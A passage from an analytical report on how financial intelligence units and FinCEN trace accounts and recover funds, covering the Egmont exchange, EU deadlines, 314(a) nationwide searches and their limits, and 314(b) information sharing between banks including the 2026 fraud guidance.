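| Requests | 1,131 | 539 |
| Unprompted disclosures | 888 | 359 |

It also counted 1,115 responses, equal to almost 99% of the number of requests it received, although some responses may have answered requests from the previous year. FinCEN can search a very large collection of reports without contacting a bank, which probably helps it keep up.

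Counts of replies don't show how fast or complete the replies were. A reply of "no record found" after five months counts the same as a list of nine accounts after two days. FinCEN's annual review also doesn't include the number of answers FinCEN received to its own 539 requests, which would matter more to an American investigator.

The US sends few requests for a country of its size. If US agencies searched FinCEN's database for as many cases in 2025 as in 2018, and each request concerned a different case, about one case in 250 led to a request to a foreign FIU. Many cases have no foreign connection, and some investigators will have used police contacts instead. Still, a suspect with one inconspicuous account abroad would often escape this kind of inquiry.

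Foreign FIUs seem to be involved more often in large cases. Of 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards, five had used the Egmont channel and 14 had used 314(a) requests. Agencies chose these cases as their strongest examples of financial intelligence, so the share among all cases is probably much lower.

### How long replies take

Egmont's targets for response times are lenient. The 2017 guidance suggests answering within one month if possible, but allows longer when an FIU has to consult outside databases or third parties. Under the 2025 principles, FIUs "are encouraged" to send at least an interim answer within 30 business days, or about six weeks. The interim answer may be partial or negative, and the principles set no fixed deadline for the complete one.

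In the Commission's 2019 report, the vast majority of EU FIUs said they replied to each other within a month. Five gave an average of a week or less, and five others gave an average of one month. Some said replies took longer when they had to get the information from banks or other authorities. These figures are old, the averages can hide a few very late replies, and FIUs may overstate their own speed. In a 2016 review of their cooperation, EU FIUs stressed that delays in hearing from each other could affect their analysis and the police action that followed.

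The outside evaluators were harsher. Egmont's analysis found delays in countries with middling marks for international cooperation, and response times of several months among some with good marks. It traced the delays to several causes:

- banks and other authorities were slow to supply information;
- complicated company structures and criminal records were hard to check;
- FIUs had too few staff, or no system for deciding which requests to answer first.

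San Marino, the only country at the top level, could often handle urgent requests within days. But the same analysis lists long delays among the weaknesses at that level and attributes them to the lack of a system for setting priorities. An FIU can apparently be very quick with requests marked urgent and slow with everything else. Under the 2017 guidance, FIUs should use the label sparingly, so an investigator can't count on it for an ordinary search for accounts.

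The analysis is a limited measure of speed. The evaluations date from 2015 to 2024, and some of the FIUs may have improved since. Egmont's researchers drew mainly on each report's key findings and recommendations, which rarely include statistics. The marks also cover the work of courts and police, so a good mark doesn't prove that the FIU is fast.

The evidence suggests that an FIU takes a few days to answer an urgent question from its own files, about a month to answer a routine one, and possibly several months if it has to ask banks. These are rough estimates, since nobody publishes a median reply time for the whole network. The delays also add up, because one reply often reveals the link needed for the next request. If money passed through three countries in turn and each FIU took a month, the search would take three months, plus the time spent preparing each request.

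### Deadlines and matching in the European Union

The EU has tried to speed up exchange among its members, which have had a separate system, FIU.net, alongside the Egmont Secure Web since 2007. The EU police agency Europol began hosting FIU.net in 2016. By 2019 FIU.net had recurring technical faults, and four FIUs told the Commission that they used the Egmont system as an equivalent alternative, even for messages within the EU.

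FIU.net includes a matching tool called Ma3tch. An FIU uses it to turn its list of subjects into a filter that doesn't expose their names. Another FIU compares the filter with its own records and learns only whether there is a probable match. If there is, it can send an ordinary request for the details. This helps an FIU find out which country to ask without first revealing a name to every other FIU.

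FIUs were slow to adopt Ma3tch. The number using it rose from 15 in February 2017 to 18 that December, and the Commission concluded that they were not using it to its full potential. The tool also compares only information that FIUs already hold, so a suspect whom no bank has reported and no FIU has asked about will produce no match, even if he has accounts in ten member states. The Egmont Group is developing a matching system for its own network, which could extend matching well beyond Europe but would probably have the same gap.

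The Commission also objected to the one-month standard. Police and judicial authorities in the EU usually exchange information within a few days under other laws, and the Commission saw no reason for FIUs to take longer. The EU left the Commission's proposed deadlines out of a directive it adopted in June 2019.

The EU's 2024 anti-money laundering directive requires an FIU that holds the requested information, or can look it up directly, to reply within five working days, or one in urgent cases. Projective Group's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Package Alert* (2025) gives July 10, 2027 as the date the wider package of rules takes full effect. The deadlines should shorten routine exchanges considerably, but they don't cover the slowest part of the work, getting information from banks that have never filed a report. They also don't bind FIUs outside the EU, so a European reply to FinCEN could still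 take a month.

The same package created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will run FIU.net and help national FIUs analyse cases together. FIUs had asked for this central support after two pilot projects, in 2016 and 2018, produced useful results but ran into differences in national law and working methods. National FIUs will still answer requests themselves. To speed up their exchanges, AMLA has sent the Commission common templates and simpler rules on consent, according to Plenitude Consulting's *AMLA finalises FIU cooperation and EPPO reporting standards*. Some of the new standards would apply from July 2027 and the more technical ones from July 2028.

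### Recalling stolen money

FIUs can move much faster when they are chasing a particular payment. Suppose a company in Texas gets an email with new bank details that appears to come from a supplier, and pays $450,000 into a thief's account overseas. The next morning the real supplier asks about the invoice, and the company tells its bank and the police. The case reaches FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, and FinCEN sends the foreign FIU the amount, date, receiving bank and account number. The foreign FIU can then ask the bank to hold the money, or order it to if the law allows.

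In fiscal 2025 the programme took 392 referrals covering 815 transactions. These totalled $362.6 million, or about $445,000 each, so the programme deals mostly with large losses. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million, of which $95.5 million went back to victims within the year. About half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, the type of fraud in the Texas example.

Victims had therefore recovered about 26% of the reported losses by the end of the year. They may recover more, because a freeze only holds the money while the foreign authorities decide whose it is. Since 2015 partners have frozen more than $1.76 billion and returned $991 million, or roughly 56% of the frozen amount. These percentages do not describe fraud in general, because victims who notice the theft after a month may never reach the programme, and their money is the most likely to be gone.

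Other organisations run similar schemes. The Recovery Asset Team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center contacts the banks that received victims' payments. INTERPOL's I-GRIP system lets police in one country ask police in another to stop a transfer. In 2024 the Egmont Group launched its own rapid response programme for online fraud, which may help victims in countries whose FIUs lack FinCEN's contacts.

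A recall is quicker than a search for all of someone's accounts because the victim's bank already knows which country and account the money went to. FinCEN therefore needs to contact only one FIU and can show an obvious link to that country. With the account number, nobody has to work out which of several customers with the same name is the right one. The foreign bank can hold the money even if the thief opened the account with a false identity. A search for every account has to start from the person, without knowing the countries or account numbers.

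Recalling a payment still depends on the receiving country's powers. Of the 139 FIUs in Egmont's 2025 survey, 97 could suspend or postpone transactions and 58 could freeze funds or other assets. FIUs without these powers must persuade a bank to act or turn to the police or a court. Some can suspend transactions only in certain circumstances, and 19 reported that they could do so at financial institutions that had already submitted a suspicion report. If the thief's bank hasn't noticed anything wrong, such an FIU may have to get the bank to file a report before stopping the payment.

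The thief can also defeat a recall by moving the money quickly. If he splits the $450,000 among accounts in three more countries on the first evening, the original account is empty by the time FinCEN's message arrives. The receiving bank can see where the money went, but each new country requires another message and another official willing to act, and the thief can move the money again in a few minutes.

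Even a failed recall can help investigators. The empty account still has an application form, a login history and a list of incoming and outgoing payments. Any of these may show the link to another country that FinCEN needs before it can send an ordinary request.

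## FinCEN's searches across thousands of institutions, from 2001

In August 2001 the US government had reason to believe that two al-Qaeda members, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, were in the United States. Both had bank accounts in their own names and used them until September 10. The next day they helped hijack American Airlines Flight 77. The government could have found them if it had known in August where they banked, according to *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a chapter of a 9/11 Commission staff study.

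Their accounts also pointed to the other three of the flight's five hijackers. On August 27 al Hazmi used his debit card to buy tickets for himself and his brother Salem. He and the pilot, Hani Hanjour, had opened savings accounts at the same small New Jersey bank at the same time and given the same address. In July he had done much the same with Majed Moqed at another small bank.

No institution filed a SAR on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks, so FinCEN's database would not have helped. The hijackers deposited about $300,000 in US accounts opened under their real names, and mostly made ordinary withdrawals and card payments. They had 35 accounts, according to a press report carried by Police1, a news site for police officers. The 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, an appendix to the same study, concludes that even in hindsight the banks had no reason to report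 the hijackers.

An agent looking for the two men would therefore have had to ask banks one at a time, and there were thousands. Commission staff thought few agents would have tried, and anyone who did would probably have called the big banks first. Calling the big banks might have worked better than the staff suggest, because the appendix records that the pair opened an account at Bank of America in San Diego in February 2000 and that al Mihdhar had another at First Union, then one of the largest banks in the country. But the agent would still have needed a subpoena for each bank, and banks usually took a long time to find and copy the records.

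The 9/11 Commission's *Government Efforts Before and After the September 11 Attacks* describes how the FBI set up a team within days of the attacks to investigate the hijackers' finances. The team became a permanent section on terrorist financing and built up a list of senior contacts at banks and card companies who would act on an urgent subpoena at night or on a holiday. Its founder told the Commission that the FBI would now find al Mihdhar "in a heartbeat". This method is fast when investigators can guess which institutions to call. Otherwise, someone has to ask all of them at once, and Congress had already given the Treasury the power to do that.

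### The law and its first years

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law on October 26, 2001, required the Treasury to write rules encouraging the authorities to share information with financial institutions about people reasonably suspected of terrorism or money laundering. The final rule, FinCEN's *Special Information Sharing Procedures To Deter Money Laundering and Terrorist Activity* (2002), went further and made the searches compulsory.

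FinCEN sent the first requests in November 2002, suspended the system after complaints from its users, and restarted it in February 2003. It sent the names as email attachments until March 2005. Since then institutions have downloaded them from a secure website.

Telling thousands of institutions about a secret investigation risks a leak. The press found out about requests in a Las Vegas criminal case in 2002 and a New York terrorism case in 2003. In the New York case, the *New York Post* telephoned the subjects and asked why the FBI was interested in them. The FBI began to weigh this risk before making each request. Institutions may not tell their customers, or almost anyone else, that FinCEN has asked about them, but the programme still had 20,095 contacts at institutions in the 2025 fiscal year.

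At first only federal law enforcement agencies could request a search. In February 2010 FinCEN opened the programme to state and local agencies, to its own staff and other parts of the Treasury, and to foreign agencies whose countries give American investigators comparable access. In practice these foreign agencies are from the European Union. A US attaché abroad checks that a foreign request comes from a legitimate body and forwards it to FinCEN, which reviews it like any other.

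Through a 314(a) request, European police can reach banks that never suspected the customer, while a request between FIUs through the Egmont channel may reach only the reports that banks have already filed. But European agencies hardly use 314(a). Foreign agencies made seven requests in 2024, compared with 111 from state and local agencies and 782 for federal investigations.

### Making a request

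Suppose a state agency is investigating a man in Ohio for laundering the proceeds of an investment fraud. It knows of two of his bank accounts and thinks he has more.

The agency files a request through FinCEN's online portal with a written certification. Under eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions*, the certification must state that each subject is engaged in terrorist activity or money laundering, or is reasonably suspected of it on credible evidence. It must also name an official whom banks can contact and give enough identifiers to distinguish each subject from others with similar names. Every subject has to be an individual, entity or organisation, so an agency couldn't name an AI agent as one.

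In money laundering cases, FinCEN also requires the requesting agency to certify that the matter is significant and that it has been unable to find the information by traditional methods. The rule sets no dollar amount for "significant". Because of the second condition, a detective would normally search the database of SARs and CTRs, and follow up the accounts found there, before asking for a nationwide search under 314(a).

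eCFR's *Special Information Sharing Procedures To Deter Money Laundering and Terrorist Activity* defines money laundering by reference to two federal criminal statutes, so a suspicion of fraud or hacking alone is not enough. An agency can often meet the test because most people who steal money also try to disguise or move it, but it needs evidence of the laundering as well as the theft.

An agency can list several subjects in one request. In the example, it might name the man, his wife and a company he runs. FinCEN also supplies aliases and variant spellings where it has them.

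### What the institution must search

Every two weeks FinCEN posts the approved requests and notifies its contacts. An institution downloads the list as a file that its own software can read. Unless the request says otherwise, it must look for:

- accounts it currently maintains for a subject;
- accounts it maintained for a subject in the past 12 months;
- certain transactions by or for a subject, and transfers of funds that a subject sent or received, in the past six months.

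The last item covers transactions and, separately, transfers of funds. The rule excludes transactions conducted through an account, so the first part mainly concerns people who use an institution without being its customer, for example by paying cash for a money order. Under the second part, if the cousin of the man in Ohio wires him $3,000 every Friday from another bank, the cousin's bank should report a match, provided it must record the transfers or keeps electronic records of them. FinCEN's fact sheet describes the six-month search more narrowly, as covering transactions "not linked to an account", so some banks may not look for such payments.

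The search can miss an account held by a suspect's company. The rule covers accounts maintained "for a named suspect" and doesn't mention beneficial owners. If the request names only the suspect, a bank might not report his company's account, even if its file lists him as the owner. The agency can avoid this by naming the company too, if it knows the company exists.

The 12-month limit also leaves out older accounts, though banks still hold details of many of them. An agency that wants to trace money from three years ago would have to ask FinCEN for a longer search.

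A search for the hijackers al Hazmi and al Mihdhar would have found the accounts they opened themselves but missed the one that received their first transfer from abroad, because it was in someone else's name. In April 2000 an organiser in Dubai wired them $5,000 through the account of a San Diego resident whom al Hazmi had met at a mosque and asked to receive the money. The resident came forward after the attacks, and the FBI concluded that he had not knowingly helped the hijackers.

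### A tick in a box

The rule requires an institution that finds a match to report the subject's name, the account number, and any identifying details the subject gave when opening the account. In practice, FinCEN asks for far less. According to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal* (2025), a notice inviting comments on the programme's burden, the institution sees the subjects listed on a secure web page, ticks the box beside each one it has matched, and clicks "submit".

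So the agency in Ohio gets a list of institutions. A match doesn't show whether the man has one account there or six, whether an account is open or closed, or how much money is in it. It may refer to a single cash transfer. To see the records, the agency needs a subpoena or another legal instrument for each institution.

This arrangement saves the banks work and reveals less about customers before a legal process begins, but it slows the investigation. Because the banks return only ticks, the agency has to write to every bank that ticked or guess which to approach first. If they also returned account numbers, the agency could choose by comparing the results with payments it had already traced.

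An institution that finds nothing doesn't reply, so FinCEN can't tell from its silence whether it searched carefully, searched badly or forgot. FinCEN's portal records downloads and responses, which could reveal that an institution never opened the list, but not that its software failed to recognise a misspelt name. FinCEN doesn't require institutions to keep records of their searches, though some do so to satisfy examiners.

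### Up to 28 days, or two in an emergency

If FinCEN approves a request just after one posting, the request waits up to 14 days for the next. Institutions then have 14 days to answer:

longest delay after approval = 14 days to posting + 14 days to answer = 28 days

If approvals fall evenly between postings, a request waits an average of seven days to be posted, so the deadline for answers comes an average of 21 days after approval. Some answers will arrive sooner, because FinCEN tells institutions to begin searching immediately, according to an instruction quoted in *FinCEN 314(a) searches*, a BankersOnline forum discussion among compliance staff. A bank with good software could answer on the first day. The 21 days exclude the time the agency takes to prepare the request and FinCEN takes to review it, for which there are no published figures.

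If the Ohio agency waits 28 days for the list and another 30 for the subpoenaed records, and those records reveal a second company, a search for that company could take 28 more days. The agency would then finish its second search on day 86.

That timetable would have been too slow before the September 11 attacks. If FinCEN had approved a request on August 27, 2001, the day al Hazmi bought the plane tickets, the last answers might not have arrived until September 24.

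Urgent requests can run faster. The rule requires institutions to report within the time each request specifies, not within a fixed two weeks, and the FFIEC examiners' manual says FinCEN notifies them more often than every two weeks if it has an emergency request to send. The 9/11 Commission reported that by 2004 law enforcement had used the emergency procedure several times and received answers "sometimes in two days". An emergency search on August 27, 2001 could have identified the hijackers' banks before the end of the month.

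FinCEN's annual review doesn't show how many emergency requests FinCEN sends now or how fully institutions answer them. In 2004 a midsize regional bank told Commission staff that it had to email 28 people to answer one request, and an FBI agent said many institutions could search only by hand. FinCEN now assumes that every institution starts with an automated search. That is probably true of nearly all large banks, but a small bank with old systems might still struggle to give a reliable answer in 48 hours.

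Institutions also don't have to report accounts that a subject opens after the search, unless FinCEN asks for continued reporting in that particular case. Without such a request, if the man in Ohio opens an account the day after a bank runs its search, the bank doesn't have to tell anyone, even if it still has his name on file. To find out about the account, FinCEN would have to request another search or wait for a SAR.

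A request doesn't require a bank to refuse the man's business or close his account, but the bank may use the request in deciding whether to keep him as a customer. It may also share information about him with another bank under section 314(b), as long as it doesn't reveal that FinCEN asked about him.

### How many searches, and how many matches

Use of the programme has more than doubled since 2021:

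| Fiscal year | Requests | Subjects | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 460 | – | – |
| 2022 | 515 | – | – |
| 2023 | 558 | 4,606 | 63 |
| 2024 | 818 | 6,503 | 112 |
| 2025 | 1,065 | 6,883 | 114 |

FinCEN attributes the increase up to 2024 to its own training and promotion, and to an online form that replaced paper in mid-2023. The same notice gives an average of 116 requests a year, but this excludes requests for federal investigations, which made up about 86% of the requests in 2024. FinCEN leaves them out because the law on government paperwork doesn't apply to them.

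The programme grew out of a terrorist attack, but almost all of its requests now concern money laundering. In fiscal 2025, 58 requests, or about 5%, concerned terrorism. From 2002 to September 2025 the share was 11%, or 886 of 8,125 requests, according to FinCEN.

Agencies still use the programme in only a small share of their investigations. If they search FinCEN's database for as many cases now as in 2018, fewer than one case in 100 leads to a 314(a) request.

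In fiscal 2025 the requests went to 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 positive responses. FinCEN doesn't say how the responses were spread among the subjects, but the average is simple to work out:

64,259 positive responses ÷ 6,883 subjects = about 9 per subject

This suggests that the typical search gives an agency plenty to follow up, though the number of matches may vary widely between subjects. For example, a businessman with 40 matches and three people with none would average 10. The average isn't a count of accounts, since one match can stand for several accounts or for none. FinCEN's notice also counts each alias as a separate subject. If the annual review does the same, the average number of matches per real person is higher than nine.

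The notice also gives a "positive hit rate" for federal requests in 2024. Institutions carried out about 78.6 million searches and confirmed about 58,700 matches, a rate between 0.07% and 0.08%. The rate is low because FinCEN asks every institution about every subject. Someone who banks at nine of 12,839 institutions will produce a hit rate of 0.07% even if the search finds all nine. The share of subjects with no match would be more informative, but FinCEN doesn't publish it.

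According to feedback that police agencies sent to FinCEN, each request turned up 10 new accounts on average, though agencies with good results had more reason to send feedback. Requests drew about 60 positive responses each in fiscal 2025, but the two figures may come from different years. If the figures are comparable, many of the positive responses must have referred to accounts the police already knew about, old transactions, unrelated people, or banks that nobody followed up with.

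One early case did far better than this average. An agent told the Commission staff about a terrorism investigation in which conventional methods had found two accounts, and a 314(a) search then found 19 more across the country. The conventional methods had therefore found less than 10% of the accounts. The agent chose the case to show what the programme could do, so it is weak evidence of the usual result, but it shows how badly competent investigators can underestimate the number of accounts when they cannot ask every bank.

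### Which institutions get the list

FinCEN describes the programme as a way to "canvas the nation's financial institutions". In 2024 it sent requests to 12,839 of them, or 2.2% of the estimated 575,873 businesses that the rule covers.

Coverage is better than the percentage makes it look, because the rule uses a very broad legal definition of a financial institution, which includes car dealers, travel agencies, pawnbrokers and people who handle property sales. More than four-fifths of the businesses are car, boat and aircraft dealers, firms involved in property closings, or local agents of money services businesses, and few of these hold accounts that a suspect could hide money in.

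Banks and credit unions matter much more, and here the figures are harder to explain away. FinCEN's notice says that about a third of the institutions it contacted in 2024 were banks or credit unions, which would be around 4,280. It counts 9,384 banks and credit unions in the country:

4,280 ÷ 9,384 = about 46%

On these numbers, more than half of all banks and credit unions didn't receive the list. "About a third" is a rough figure, but even if 40% of the recipients were banks and credit unions, that would be only 5,136, or 55% of the country's total. Some groups may use one contact for several affiliated banks, so the true coverage could be higher.

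The missing institutions are probably small. If FinCEN reaches all the largest banks, the list could cover the great majority of deposits and customers while missing half the institutions. FinCEN doesn't publish the names of those it contacts, so outsiders can't check this. The Federal Reserve's *Special Information Sharing Procedures to Deter Money Laundering and Terrorist Activity*, its copy of the guidance for bank examiners, refers to banks "designated as 314(a) participants". A bank names its contact person through its federal regulator.

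A gap among small banks could still matter a lot. Al Hazmi had accounts at two small banks in New Jersey. A careful criminal who learned that a credit union wasn't on the list would have good reason to open an account there.

Coverage of money services businesses, which include money transmitters, looks thinner. Broker-dealers and mutual funds made up nearly 15% of the recipients in 2024, and the remaining half or so were other kinds of institutions. Even if all the institutions in that remaining group were money services businesses, they would make up less than a quarter of the 28,456 principal firms FinCEN estimates are operating. Here too, the largest firms may handle most of the business.

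Suppose the man in Ohio has 10 accounts by the time the answers come in. Four are in his own name at three banks on FinCEN's list. Another is at a credit union that isn't on the list, and he opened one more after the banks ran their searches. Two belong to his company, and two are in his cousins' names. If the request names only him, the three banks may each report a match, and their records would then show four accounts, a completeness of 40%. If the agency also names the company, and its banks are on the list, completeness rises to 60%. Repeating the search a month later might find the new account. The credit union account would still be missing, and so would the cousins' accounts, unless a recent transfer to or from the man led the agency to them.

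### False matches and thin identifiers

FinCEN received 23 comments on its 2025 notice, 15 of them about 314(a), and summarised them in its *Supporting Statement* to the White House budget office, which reviews the paperwork that federal agencies demand. Almost all of the 15 supported this kind of information sharing. The most common complaint was about false matches. Of eight organisations that commented, six asked FinCEN to require as many identifiers as possible in each request.

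A false match usually starts in the bank's software. If a request gives only a common name and an old address, the software may flag dozens of customers, and an employee has to open each file. FinCEN estimates that a clear result takes two to five minutes per subject, while a doubtful one can take 15 minutes to two and a quarter hours. The employee may also call the agency for more details, and one commenter asked for better contact information for these calls.

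Most of these false matches presumably never reach the police, because the employee rules them out before ticking a box. How many get through is unknown. FinCEN calls the 58,700 matches of 2024 "confirmed", but it was the banks that confirmed them. A bank that can't decide might well tick the box to be safe, since it is probably more likely to get into trouble for missing a real suspect than for naming a stranger.

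In its notice, FinCEN asked how often automated searches flag the wrong person and whether they ever miss a true match. One commenter replied that the rate of false matches was high and that FinCEN's estimates didn't reflect it. FinCEN answered that the commenter hadn't given enough information for it to judge. The programme's precision is still unmeasured after more than 20 years.

One commenter proposed requiring agencies to supply the same details banks must collect from new customers. This would remove many false matches, but it would also exclude cases in which the police know only a name and a rough age, which may be when they most need help. FinCEN didn't adopt the idea, though it said it would continue to consider the comments for future action.

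Full identifiers don't guarantee a match either. When the hijackers opened accounts, some bank employees entered a date of birth or a visa number in the Social Security field, so a search that required the correct number would have missed those accounts. Name searches can match too many people or miss the right one. An official at one large institution told Commission staff that New York City alone had 85 people called Mohamed Atta. Ali Abdul Aziz Ali sent most of the hijackers' transfers from Dubai, but a bank that had shortened his name would not have found him by searching for his alias, Ammar al Baluchi.

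### Who pays for the searches

The programme costs an investigating agency very little, and FinCEN spends about $1.1 million a year on staff to run it. The institutions do nearly all the work. FinCEN estimates that federal requests alone cost them $637 million in 2024, which comes to nearly $11,000 for each confirmed match.

That estimate depends heavily on how long a search takes. FinCEN assumed four minutes per subject, including the time to report a match. It had raised the figure to 32 minutes in 2022, after institutions complained, but went back to four in 2025 because, it said, most institutions search automatically and most results are clear. At 32 minutes per subject, the labour cost of the 2024 searches would be about $5 billion. At a few seconds, which seems plausible for a big bank that runs the whole list through its software at once, the cost would be a small fraction of the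 official estimate.

Some small institutions say the average doesn't describe them. A commenter from a small credit union said the matching software was expensive and still left work to do by hand. Another said its staff could take one or two days to review a request. But one commenter called the process manageable for a small community bank and said two weeks was generally enough, and another said it cost their institution very little.

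FinCEN replied that its figure was an average for each subject, that a request has about five subjects, and that the commenters' estimates were broadly consistent with this. But five subjects at four minutes each take 20 minutes, far less than the credit union's estimate of two days. Perhaps the credit union meant the time to search the whole fortnightly list, which averaged about 265 subjects in fiscal 2025. At four minutes each, they would take almost 18 hours, or about two working days. FinCEN conceded that small institutions with manual processes may need more time than the average.

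One commenter asked FinCEN to send requests no more than once a month. This would spare small banks some work, but it would raise the longest delay from 28 days to about 45 if banks still had two weeks to answer. FinCEN defended the current deadline by saying agencies need to act before criminals change their methods.

### The privacy objection

One member of the public told FinCEN that the government should need a warrant and a justified cause before searching for someone's accounts. No judge sees a 314(a) request. The investigating agency certifies that it suspects the subject, FinCEN reviews the paperwork, and thousands of institutions then search for the subject. The rule treats their answers as reports required by federal law, so the Right to Financial Privacy Act's usual limits on federal access to customers' bank records do not apply.

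FinCEN didn't directly address the demand for a warrant in its response to the comments, though it repeated in the same document that a match is only a lead. Commission staff had made the similar point in 2004 that, without legal process, an institution can say only whether the person has an account there.

This defence is fair on what the police learn, since the name of someone's bank reveals much less than a statement, but it's weaker on what the banks learn. From each request, thousands of private companies learn that the government suspects a particular person of a serious crime, and the rule allows them to consider this when deciding whether to open or keep an account. An innocent person could lose an account and never find out why, because the bank isn't allowed to disclose that FinCEN asked. Two commenters wanted clearer limits on how long institutions can keep the information, and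 one of them also asked for stronger encryption and audits.

Some experts cited by the Commission staff wanted to go much further than 314(a) and let counterterrorism officials search private financial data directly, so that an officer could identify a suspect's associates within 30 seconds. The staff thought this would be extremely useful and might happen "someday", but would need sweeping changes in the law. Another obstacle, they said, was that the country had no single database to search. In its submission after the 2025 comments, FinCEN reported that it had looked for a government or commercial source that could replace the banks' answers and found none.

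## Banks sharing information with each other, from 2001

An investigator has to supply a name for a 314(a) search. Bank staff often notice an odd payment before any investigator does, when they have only the payment and a record of the phone that sent it. Section 314(b) of the same 2001 law lets them ask other banks what those banks know.

Only financial institutions and their associations can use 314(b), so a detective can't send a question through it. Investigators later learn what the banks found, mainly from SARs.

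### Four conditions for sharing

Any institution that the BSA requires to run an anti-money-laundering programme may take part, including banks, brokers, insurers, casinos and money transmitters. eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions* sets out what it has to do:

1. **Register.** The institution sends FinCEN a notice, which lasts one year.
2. **Check the other institution.** Before sharing, it takes reasonable steps to confirm that the other one has registered too, usually by looking it up on FinCEN's list of participants.
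3. **Share for a permitted purpose.** It must be trying to identify or report activity that it suspects may involve terrorism or money laundering. The recipient may use the information for that purpose, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to comply with the BSA.
4. **Protect the information.** It needs adequate procedures to keep what it receives secure and confidential.

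An institution that meets these conditions gets a "safe harbor", which protects it from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the people concerned. It loses this protection if it breaks the conditions, for example by letting its registration lapse.

A bank may share the facts behind a suspicious activity report (SAR) with other banks, but not the SAR itself, in case the customer finds out about it. *Breaking Down Barriers*, by Datos Insights, a research firm that advises the financial industry, recommends describing activity as "unusual" or "questionable", because the word "suspicious" could hint at a SAR.

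### One device, three names

Suppose four strangers pay a total of $48,000 into an account in a student's name at Bank A. Within an hour, someone sends $20,000 of it to a retired nurse's account at Bank B and $28,000 to a cleaning company's account at Bank C. The student's account looks like a mule account, one that a criminal uses to move stolen money.

An analyst at Bank A confirms that both banks are on FinCEN's list and writes to them. She gives the amounts, times and account numbers, along with the internet address and device number that Bank A logged when someone approved the transfers. She asks whether either bank has seen the device before.

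Bank B finds that someone used the same device to log in to the nurse's account 20 minutes after the money arrived. Bank C finds that someone used the same device to apply for the cleaning company's account. The three accounts have different names and taxpayer numbers, but one person probably operates all of them.

A 314(a) search for the student would have found his account at Bank A, and might have found the transfers to the other two. It wouldn't have shown that one person controlled all three accounts, because institutions search for a name and report only whether they found a match.

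The device can also lead to accounts that have no payments in common. Bank C might search its logs and find that the device opened a fourth account, in a fourth name, which never exchanged money with the other three. Following the payments would have missed that account.

Some of these links are weak. Everyone in a student hall may share one internet address, and a criminal can change theirs with a cheap privacy service. A device number is better evidence, though a couple may bank on the same tablet, and a careful criminal could buy a separate phone for each account. An AI agent that runs on rented computers might leave only the internet address of a data centre that thousands of other customers also use.

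Banks can also compare behaviour. Examples from the U.S. Department of the Treasury include a new payee followed immediately by a large transfer, several accounts with similar identifying details, and logins from places far apart. Such patterns seldom prove that one person runs two accounts, but a person can't hide them by buying another phone.

### How the answer reaches investigators

If the replies give Bank A reason to suspect money laundering, it has to file a SAR. The three banks can also file one jointly, and they may discuss its contents while they prepare it. An investigator who searches for the student would find all three accounts in a joint SAR, but three separate SARs, each about a different customer, might never appear in the same search.

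A request for information can itself lead the bank that receives it to file a SAR. FinCEN's *314(b) Participation and Reporting* describes a bank that received a request, analysed its own customer's activity as a result, and filed a SAR. In the example, Bank C might never have looked at the cleaning company without a request.

As with a 314(a) request, an innocent person can lose an account without learning why. The nurse may be a victim of identity theft, but Bank B can still close her account because of what Bank A told it. Closing accounts also makes more work for investigators, because a criminal who loses three accounts will probably open more, which investigators then have to find.

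### The dispute over fraud

The statute and the rule mention only terrorism and money laundering. Bank staff often want to discuss suspected fraud, and for years many doubted that the safe harbor covered it.

FinCEN first addressed the doubt in June 2009, when it told banks they could share information about transactions that might involve the proceeds of "specified unlawful activities", the long list of crimes that can underlie a money laundering charge. The Treasury inspector general's *FinCEN's 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN's Attention* (2017) records that officials at the bank regulators said banks were still worried about taking part. By December 2012 about 4,000 institutions had joined, 18% of the number in the compulsory 314(a) programme. After a further fact sheet in 2013, participation reached about 5,500 by the end of 2015.

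Some institutions wanted a clearer statement, and NAFCU, the credit union trade body, had pressed for 314(b) to include fraud, according to its *FinCEN issues new fact sheet on information sharing*. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) partly met this request. It listed fraud among the crimes that can lie behind laundering, and said banks didn't need to identify specific proceeds as long as they had a reasonable basis to believe that the activity might involve laundering. FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, said this addressed "some uncertainty" about sharing information on fraud and cybercrime, in remarks quoted by the law firm Debevoise (2020). But Datos Insights found that some institutions continued to restrict what they shared about fraud.

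On June 12, 2026, FinCEN replaced the 2020 fact sheet with one that states outright that suspected fraud is covered. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) sets out the legal argument, which runs roughly as follows:

- Section 314(b) protects sharing about suspected money laundering.
- Money laundering includes certain transactions with the proceeds of a listed crime, such as those meant to promote it.
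- The listed crimes include many kinds of fraud.
- A bank that suspects fraud may therefore share what it knows.

Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, is not convinced that this settles the question. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, he said the law protects sharing information about money laundering and terrorist financing, not about fraud itself. No court has tested the safe harbor, so nobody knows whether a judge would accept FinCEN's reading. Customers can still sue, even if the bank eventually wins.

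Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, was more favourable, telling the same publication that FinCEN had stated its position unambiguously and backed it with legal reasoning, which should give banks enough clarity to share information. He accepted that guidance isn't binding in the way a law or regulation is. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the fact sheet but asked Congress and other agencies for a clearer safe harbor. A later administration could rewrite the guidance.

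FinCEN's argument seems strongest once a victim has paid, because the money is then the proceeds of fraud and moving it may well be laundering. The argument is weaker when a fraud fails before anyone pays, because there is nothing to launder. A court that read the statute narrowly might leave a bank unprotected in that case. This should rarely matter for tracing accounts, since the accounts investigators most want to find have usually received money.

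### What changed in June 2026

Law firms disagree about how much is new. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* describes the guidance as a significant broadening, though one that leaves the law and the rules as they were. Stipano called it "largely consistent" with what FinCEN had said before. The two fact sheets differ mainly in how explicit they are:

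| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Allowed if it may involve laundering | Suspicion of fraud is enough |
| Technical data | Internet addresses | Also device numbers, locations and monitoring alerts |
| Sharing in real time | Not mentioned | Allowed |
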